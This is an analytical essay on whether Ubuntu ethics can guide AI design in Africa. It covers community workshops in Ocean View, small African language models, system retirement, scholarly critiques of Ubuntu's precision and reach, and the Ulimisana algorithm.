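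Something similar already exists in Mavoko, a flood-prone area near Nairobi. Ryakitimbo reports that residents there helped build the network that carries flood alerts, and that they check the risks themselves. She works with LocNet, the initiative that supported the project, and gives no figures on how many warnings were right.

### What people in Ocean View asked for

Better evidence on building with a community comes from Ocean View, a poor township in Cape Town that the apartheid government created in 1968 for people it had forced out of nearby areas. Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues (2026), in *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities*, held three full-day workshops there with a local arts organisation, whose leaders helped plan and run them. Local artists opened each workshop by performing or painting their idea of AI. Participants tried chatbots,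 learned to ask "what if" questions, and then designed systems for their own community. Twenty-four people came to the first workshop, 18 to the second and 12 to the third.

They wanted AI that speaks Afrikaaps, the local way of speaking, and works without an internet connection. Cost came up repeatedly, and one man asked whether 50 rand should go "towards the robot" or towards bread. One group designed AlvinBot, a hub that would offer free information offline and help people write CVs. Another wanted a home security system that recognises fingerprints. Hoffman's preference for local, offline systems matches these wishes well, but many of the wishes were for individual or household services that anyone might want, whatever their philosophy.

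Some older participants worried about losing their place in the community. One woman explained that young people learn from their elders' mistakes, and that if AI becomes smarter, "we will become valueless". Zhao and colleagues suspected the same displacement among American ChatGPT users, but here the people who would no longer be asked described it themselves. In the invented Samburu example, the tool could reply to some questions with the name of an elder who knows the answer.

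The study is limited because its organisers recruited people they already knew, and half the participants had stopped coming by the end. The designs were also speculative, so they show what some residents want but not whether it would work.

### Who decides which stories a machine learns from?

Hoffman calls storytelling a technology and says people are all "living and breathing data workers" because AI companies train their systems on what people write and post. She therefore concludes that people should decide which stories to share. Her African Folktales Project works with teachers, and she imagines an AI system that teachers would develop and run themselves.

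She is less consistent about whether people have this choice today. In the podcast she says there is "no way to really opt out", since even WhatsApp messages will feed some AI system, but a few minutes later she says people decide whether to give corporations access. Both can be true if the first describes today's commercial platforms and the second describes how a new system ought to work. Calling everyone a data worker also groups people whose posts ended up in a training set with people hired to label data. In 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Nairobi had earned less than two dollars an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Their complaint about pay and trauma is more urgent than a complaint about posts being used for training.

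Suppose an old song names a well that holds water when the others are dry. The herders may want the tool to use the song but don't want the agency, or a rival community, to learn where the well is. Engineers can't easily remove a song from a model once they have trained the model on it. The engineers should keep the songs and reports on a device in the village, in a separate file that the model searches when needed, so that someone can delete an entry if the elders change their minds.

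### How much can a small model do?

Hoffman prefers small language models partly because African developers can hardly afford to build a large one without Western money. A small one is affordable. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) presents a University of Cape Town model that covers all eleven of South Africa's official written languages. MzansiLM has 125 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Training took about 27 hours on four processors. If each processor rents for two dollars an hour, that costs a little over 200 dollars, although salaries and failed attempts would cost far more.

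MzansiLM does well only at narrow tasks. After training on the single task of turning lists of facts into isiXhosa sentences, it scored 20.65 on a measure of overlap with human-written text. Aya, a model about a hundred times larger, scored 8.9. Without that training, MzansiLM scored zero, as did a version trained on many tasks at once. Aya was much better at writing isiXhosa headlines. When MzansiLM had to reason from only a few examples, it did little better than guessing.

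A lack of text may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. Afrikaans and English make up about 84% of MzansiLM's training text, and when the researchers limited their share, the model got worse. Around a million South Africans speak isiNdebele at home, but the language makes up only 0.02% of the text. Samburu has far fewer speakers, so a Samburu model would have to learn mostly from other people's languages, even if the community built it.

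Running a model offline is easier. Ryakitimbo describes a guide, partly funded by LocNet, to AI tools that work on phones and small computers without a connection. In *Africa's First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller*, Shikwambane writes that a competition cut the size of InkubaLM, an African model, by 75% without loss of performance, though this is the developer's own account. Few people seem to use such models so far. The magazine Acumen reports that in a show of hands at a technology festival in Barcelona, almost nobody had used a small model built by and for their own community.

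A critic could ask why herders should settle for weaker technology. The best commercial models explain, translate and reason far better than anything that runs on a cheap phone, and people in rich countries will go on using them. If aid agencies adopted Hoffman's preference as a rule, poor communities might end up with worse tools, even if the agencies had good ethical reasons for the rule.

Hoffman's best reply is that the drought tool has a narrow job. It has to recognise the names of wells, sort reports and read out a summary, and MzansiLM's results suggest that a small model can learn tasks of roughly this kind. A small model would also work without a signal, and no company in San Francisco could withdraw it or raise the price. But this reply doesn't cover a herder who wants to know why his calves are dying. He would be better off with a large model whenever he can reach one, so the community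 should be free to use both. The community will depend on outsiders for any rainfall forecasts anyway, because these come from satellites and large computers elsewhere.

### When should builders switch a system off?

Hoffman's most original demand is that builders plan for a system's retirement. She told the Humanitarian Leadership Academy about students in California who built an exam revision app and were to delete it, with all its data, once the revision period was over. She compares this with the huts of her mother's community, which people built from local materials and could easily rebuild. Deciding at the start when a system should end limits how much data accumulates and stops an agency from keeping software running just because it has already paid for it.

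Hoffman says that an AI system should go once the problem is solved and also "once the project is over", as if these were the same. Droughts, unlike exams, come back, and aid projects usually end when their funding runs out. The Horn of Africa had five failed rainy seasons in a row between 2020 and 2022, and a three-year project that began in 2019 would have switched off its warnings partway through. By then some herders might have stopped sending out scouts, which would leave them worse off than if the project had never started.

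The demand still makes sense if retirement depends on a condition instead of a date. The agency and the herders could agree to keep the tool until the community votes to end it or a radio service does the job as well. The agency would set aside money for repairs and train local people to take over, and the herders would keep sending some scouts so that the skill isn't lost. Reports about pasture could be deleted after each season, even while the tool stays in use. AlvinBot would need the same approach, since people in Ocean View will keep needing jobs and information. For services like these, Hoffman's idea amounts to regular review with a real option to stop, which is more useful than planned retirement.

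### Who would answer for a false alarm?

Hoffman wants citizens' assemblies to make these decisions. She belongs to a group that wants to create public spaces where people can question governments and have a say in technology. Political scientists usually use the term more strictly, for a group chosen by lot that hears evidence and makes recommendations, as Ireland's assembly did before the 2018 referendum on abortion. The stricter version would suit the Samburu example better. An open meeting favours people with time and status, while a lottery might pick a young herder who is away with the cattle, and the organisers would then have to go and find him. Hoffman says she is often more interested in who stayed away, and why, than in inviting more people. Anyone repeating the Ocean View workshops could usefully start with that question.

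Her last demand is that each individual should be accountable for how the community is shaped. Suppose a herder falsely reports that a good pasture is dry so that he can keep it for his own animals. His neighbours will find out sooner or later, and he has to go on living with them, so accountability could work very well. It works much less well for an engineer in Nairobi who makes the alarm too sensitive. If families sell their cattle cheaply because of a drought that never comes, she may never meet them. The agency would need to agree in writing, before the first warning goes out, who will compensate them.

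## Is Ubuntu definite enough to guide decisions about AI?

Nobody seems to have published a criticism that names Hoffman's argument. The scholars who doubt that Ubuntu can guide decisions about AI write about Ubuntu-based ethics in general, and only some of their objections apply to hers.

### Would a developer do anything differently?

In a July 2025 post for Afrika Techno Policy, Anye Nyamnjoh, a researcher at the University of Cape Town, says that in much of the literature, writers list the harms of AI, introduce Ubuntu as the answer, and then praise care, solidarity and harmony without showing what anyone should do differently. Nyamnjoh asks whether Ubuntu is changing AI ethics or only giving existing principles "a warmer cultural tone".

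Some of Hoffman's advice may not depend on Ubuntu. A developer might consult users, keep costs low and support local languages simply because these are good engineering practice. Her right to relate gives more distinctive guidance, because it treats the herders' loss of their river to a data centre as a harm even if they receive full compensation.

Nyamnjoh finds a similar exception in work on privacy and individual consent. A woman who sends her DNA to a testing company also reveals part of her brother's without his consent. On a relational view, individual permission isn't enough, and the people affected need some shared oversight of how companies use the data, which would change what a company has to do. But Nyamnjoh notes that feminist ethics supports the same conclusion, so Ubuntu isn't the only way to reach it.

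### Metz's principle

Lawyers complained that Ubuntu was vague long before anyone applied it to AI. Metz (2011) quotes a South African commentator who said that the meaning of ubuntu in law "depends on what a judge had for breakfast". Metz replies by turning Ubuntu into the principle that people act rightly when they honour relationships of shared identity and solidarity.

People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we", take pride or feel shame in what the group does, and coordinate their plans. They show solidarity when they help one another for the other person's sake. Workers and managers may identify with the same firm without showing much solidarity, and an anonymous donor shows solidarity without sharing an identity with the recipients. Metz thinks morality requires both, which together are roughly what English speakers mean by friendship in a broad sense.

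The word "honour" matters because Metz doesn't want people to maximise friendly relationships by any means. Otherwise a doctor would be allowed to kill one healthy person and use the organs to save three others, who would go on to have more relationships between them. Metz permits treating someone in a very unfriendly way only when it is necessary to prevent or correct comparable unfriendliness by that person, and the healthy person has done nothing of the kind.

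Metz's principle also provides a standard for telling right relationships from wrong ones, which Hoffman's argument lacked. By this standard, a landowner wrongs his serfs even if the arrangement is peaceful, because he gives them orders instead of coordinating with them, and does so for his own benefit.

Metz applies African ethics to AI in a chapter of *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), edited by Beatrice Okyere-Manu. In one of his cases, a house is on fire and a household robot can save only one of two people: its owner's mother, who is old and sick, or a visitor, who is young and healthy. A robot programmed to maximise welfare might save the visitor, who probably has more good years ahead. Metz would program it to save the mother, at least by default, because the family has a long relationship with her. The robot has no such relationship itself, but Metz treats it as a tool,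 so the duty belongs to the people who design and use it.

This answer is definite, and it shows more about what is distinctive in African ethics than another of Metz's cases. There, a self-driving car can get two badly injured passengers to hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. Metz says it must not, but accepts that Kantians would agree, since he and Kantians both think human dignity rules it out. He suggests that Kantians may find it harder to explain why family comes first, but leaves this open.

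Putting existing relationships first is less attractive outside the home. Metz also imagines a doctor who programs a robot to nurse a long-standing patient. He thinks the doctor would be wrong to let the robot neglect this patient whenever another doctor's patient has slightly greater needs. A hospital that always put existing relationships first would give worse care to new arrivals, such as refugees, whom no doctor there has known for long. This is a serious objection to the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is vague.

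### What the precise version leaves out

The philosopher Anthony Oyowe doubts that Metz can derive individual rights from Ubuntu. If communal harmony is the most basic value, it's hard to see why a community should respect one person's freedom when that freedom disturbs the harmony. If individual dignity is just as basic, Oyowe argues, the theory is no longer really communitarian. Metz answers that dignity comes from each person's capacity for friendly relationships, so respecting individuals and valuing community are closely connected. In a reply to Oyowe, Metz (2014) defends his claim that this account of dignity supports a wide range of individual rights.

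A developer who only wants guidance may not care whether the theory deserves the name Ubuntu, but it matters for Hoffman's argument because she offers Ubuntu as a different starting point. If the theory ends up depending on the dignity of each individual, her approach differs less from a rights-based framework than it first appears.

Metz's principle also can't support everything Hoffman says about land. A river can't share an identity with anyone or show solidarity. Metz leaves out God, ancestors and the "life force" that many African thinkers find throughout nature, because he wants a principle that people of different beliefs in a modern society can accept.

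Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), whose work Nyamnjoh summarises, instead treat nature as a living part of a chain that includes ancestors, deities and future generations, so that polluting a river is a spiritual wrong as well as physical damage. This fits Hoffman's remarks about the Ewaso Nyiro River much better, but it depends on beliefs that many Kenyans and most AI developers don't hold. Metz may have a similar problem. In *How not to ground an African moral theory*, Flikschuh (2025) argues that he too relies on metaphysics when he derives people's moral status from their capacities, and asks whether he is rejecting only African metaphysics.

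So Hoffman can adopt a fairly precise principle about people or a richer view that includes land, but nobody has yet shown how to combine them.

### Does Ubuntu speak for Africa?

Hoffman calls Ubuntu "pan African". In *Ethics of AI in Africa* (2025), Kinfe Yilma, a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, checked whether African governments treat it that way. Yilma read the five national AI strategies then available in English, from Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. None names Ubuntu. Benin's comes closest, listing people, the planet, peace and solidarity among its key concepts, but it doesn't explain how to apply them. The African Union's July 2024 strategy mentions Ubuntu in passing, recommending that future ethical guidelines "respect" it.

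Yilma also questions how important Ubuntu is in South Africa. The country led the work on an AI blueprint for Africa, but Yilma found no trace of Ubuntu in it. South Africa's final constitution also dropped the word, which had appeared in the interim one. Yilma cites research by Christian Gade, who concluded that Ubuntu played no significant role in the truth and reconciliation process. Desmond Tutu's defence of the process in terms of Ubuntu came out after most of the hearings.

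The national strategies are weak evidence of what people value because, as Yilma points out, ministries for digital affairs led most of the drafting. Also, few scholars claim that Ubuntu is an important tradition in Egypt or Mauritius, so its absence from their strategies is unsurprising.

Yilma does record one case in which Ubuntu influenced international policy. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem helped draft the UNESCO Recommendation that 46 African states endorsed. She explains that the drafters added its passage on interconnected societies to bring in Ubuntu, along with Buddhism and Taoism. UNESCO's views therefore resemble Hoffman's partly because the drafters meant to include Ubuntu. Yilma complains that the passage gives a developer nothing specific to do.

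An ethical idea can be right without being popular. Metz draws on African thought because he expects any long-standing tradition to contain some insight into human life, and he adds that majorities can be wrong, as many Americans were about slavery. If he is right, Ubuntu's merit doesn't depend on whether Ghana's AI strategy mentions it, just as the merit of Kant's ethics doesn't depend on whether Germany's strategy mentions Kant.

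This reply protects Hoffman's universal argument but not her narrower one about "predominantly communal" African cultures, because that argument depends on what people across the continent believe and do. Using one southern African word to represent the whole continent can also lead people to overlook other African ideas. In *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, the abstract for an October 2025 seminar, Nyamnjoh complains that debates about AI often treat Ubuntu as Africa's only contribution, and warns of tokenism.

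### When an elder refuses

A community may appear to agree only because its most powerful members have decided for everyone. Mensah and van Wynsberghe argue, from an African feminist position, that patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu can keep women at the margins. They point to the mines and electronic waste sites that the AI industry depends on, which often displace or harm women who farm and care for families in rural areas. If a mining company asks "the community" for permission but meets only male elders, the meeting may be harmonious and still be unjust. Mensah and van Wynsberghe want to revise Ubuntu rather than abandon it, so that it accounts for unequal power between men and women and requires people to repair the harm they cause.

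Hoffman's interest in who stayed away from a meeting helps a little, but it doesn't settle what to do if an elder attends but refuses to let his community record his stories for a language model.

The moderate communitarianism of Kwame Gyekye, who rejected Menkiti's idea of earned personhood, is useful here. In *Tradition and Modernity* (1997), Gyekye argues that a community shapes its members without wholly determining them. They can still think for themselves and criticise the customs they grew up with, so they have individual rights, as well as strong duties to help meet everyone's needs. Gyekye drew mainly on the thought of the Akan people of Ghana, so applying his theory here adds something to Ubuntu.

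On Gyekye's view, the elder's neighbours may tell him that he ought to share his stories, and they may be right, but that doesn't entitle them to record him secretly. Gyekye accepted that the needs of the community can sometimes outweigh an individual's right, and he gave no exact rule for when. If the elder is the only person who knows where to find water in a severe drought, his right to keep silent is much weaker.

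Metz's principle gives much the same result. He values relationships that people enter and continue voluntarily, and an elder who keeps a family story to himself isn't treating anyone badly enough to justify forcing him to share it, though he might be if he kept a well secret while his neighbours went thirsty. Metz also bases dignity on the capacity for relationships, not on how well someone has used it, so a man the whole village shuns has as much dignity as its most respected elder. Hoffman's phrase "good standing in community" doesn't protect the shunned man in this way.

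But Metz and Gyekye don't always agree. In the hospital, Gyekye would probably send the nursing robot to the sicker patient, out of concern for everyone's needs, while Metz would keep it with the one the doctor has known for years. In *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*, Christopher Woodard uses some of Metz's ideas to sketch another version of Gyekye's approach. A developer who has decided to follow "African ethics" would still have to choose between such theories.

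### Can anyone program Ubuntu?

Rennie Naidoo, who worries about what humanlike AI will do to South African relationships, doubts that anyone can put Ubuntu into a machine. In an article for ITWeb, adapted from a March 2026 paper in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, Naidoo welcomes African datasets and better support for local languages but says Ubuntu "cannot be reduced to data". A chatbot can write a moving message to a bereaved family, but it can't share their grief and has no obligation to them afterwards. Naidoo also fears an "inequality of presence", in which people with money can reach a human being and everyone else has to use an automated system.

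Naidoo is convincing about what a chatbot lacks, and Hoffman could agree. But a designer can follow an ethical principle without building a machine that has ethics. For example, a bank that takes Naidoo's warning seriously could make it easy for every customer to reach a clerk, without needing software that cares about them.

A group at the University of Johannesburg has applied Ubuntu more directly, by basing an optimisation algorithm on it. Tini's summary of his podcast interview with Hoffman mentions an "ulimi sana algorithm" that "optimizes AI for cooperation instead of competition", though the wording may be his and not hers. Tshifhiwa Maumela made the algorithm the subject of a doctoral thesis, *A meta-heuristic optimisation algorithm based on ubuntu philosophy* (2021). The algorithm's name, usually written as one word, comes from a southern African custom, also called *letsema*, in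 which neighbours help to work one another's fields.

An optimisation algorithm scores many possible solutions to a problem, changes them, and scores them again in search of a better one. *Introducing ulimisana optimization algorithm based on ubuntu philosophy* (2020) describes how the designers turned Ubuntu into such a method:

1. They created a score called the "Ubuntu Incentive", which the algorithm tries to improve. They based it on mechanism design, the part of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good result for the group.
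2. They took the rules of behaviour from Bantu proverbs about how members of a community should act.
3. They examined how trust affects whether the group reaches Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.
4. They compared several mathematical versions of the algorithm, and then tested it against other algorithms on standard mathematical problems.

Ulimisana solved the test problems and beat the other algorithms on some of them, but on most it came second to particle swarm optimisation, a 1995 method inspired partly by flocks of birds. In that method, each possible solution moves partly towards the best point it has found and partly towards the best point others have found. So sharing information within a group was already common in this kind of software, and people don't generally think that particle swarm optimisation makes AI more ethical.

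Maumela, Nelwamondo and Marwala (2022) later tested Ulimisana on a stock portfolio. *Portfolio Optimisation Using Ulimisana Optimisation Algorithm* compares it with particle swarm optimisation and grey wolf optimisation. The other two methods achieved high returns for the risk they took, but only by repeatedly breaking the limits on how much of each asset to hold. Ulimisana stayed within the limits and spread the money more widely, which the researchers considered better for managing risk.

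These results are useful to engineers, but they concern a search method, not an ethical theory. The cooperation is between possible solutions in a computer, and the user decides what counts as a good one. Ulimisana could balance a portfolio of arms manufacturers or one of hospitals. If an engineer used it to ration water fairly, the fairness would come from the decision to count every family's needs. The method is also hard to reconcile with Metz's version of Ubuntu, because an optimiser maximises a score, and Metz denies that people may do this with relationships. The engineer would first have to add firm limits, such as a minimum amount of water for each family.

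### Building trust in a hospital

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, apply Ubuntu to how people build AI systems rather than to the software. They see trust as a moral relationship that develops over time between the people who make a system and those who live with it, and they object to treating it as something a developer can certify with a checklist. They propose four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity", which means openly explaining the reasons for design choices.

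One of their examples is a system that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics. Patients, doctors, pharmacists and developers would first meet to agree on a goal, such as reducing unnecessary prescriptions without delaying treatment. Doctors and the community would then help decide which data to use, and patients could control later uses of their own data without being penalised. Before launch, the same groups would agree on how to measure success, including whether the system sends doctors so many alerts that they stop reading them. Afterwards, the hospital would audit the system regularly and go back to an earlier version if an update made its advice worse. A committee representing everyone involved would oversee this.

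This example is much more specific than the general praise of harmony that Nyamnjoh criticises. But it is an illustration rather than a trial, so it gives no evidence that patients would trust the system more. Amugongo and colleagues also accept that their principles may overlap with others, and a hospital could adopt most of these steps without knowing about Ubuntu.

Their call for "collective informed consent" goes further, because a hospital might have a signed form from every patient and still have to stop if the community objected. This protects relatives and neighbours whom the data also affect. But it also gives a great deal of power to whoever speaks for the community. If the hospital lets a local chief choose the community's representatives, the women whom Mensah and van Wynsberghe worry about may be left out.
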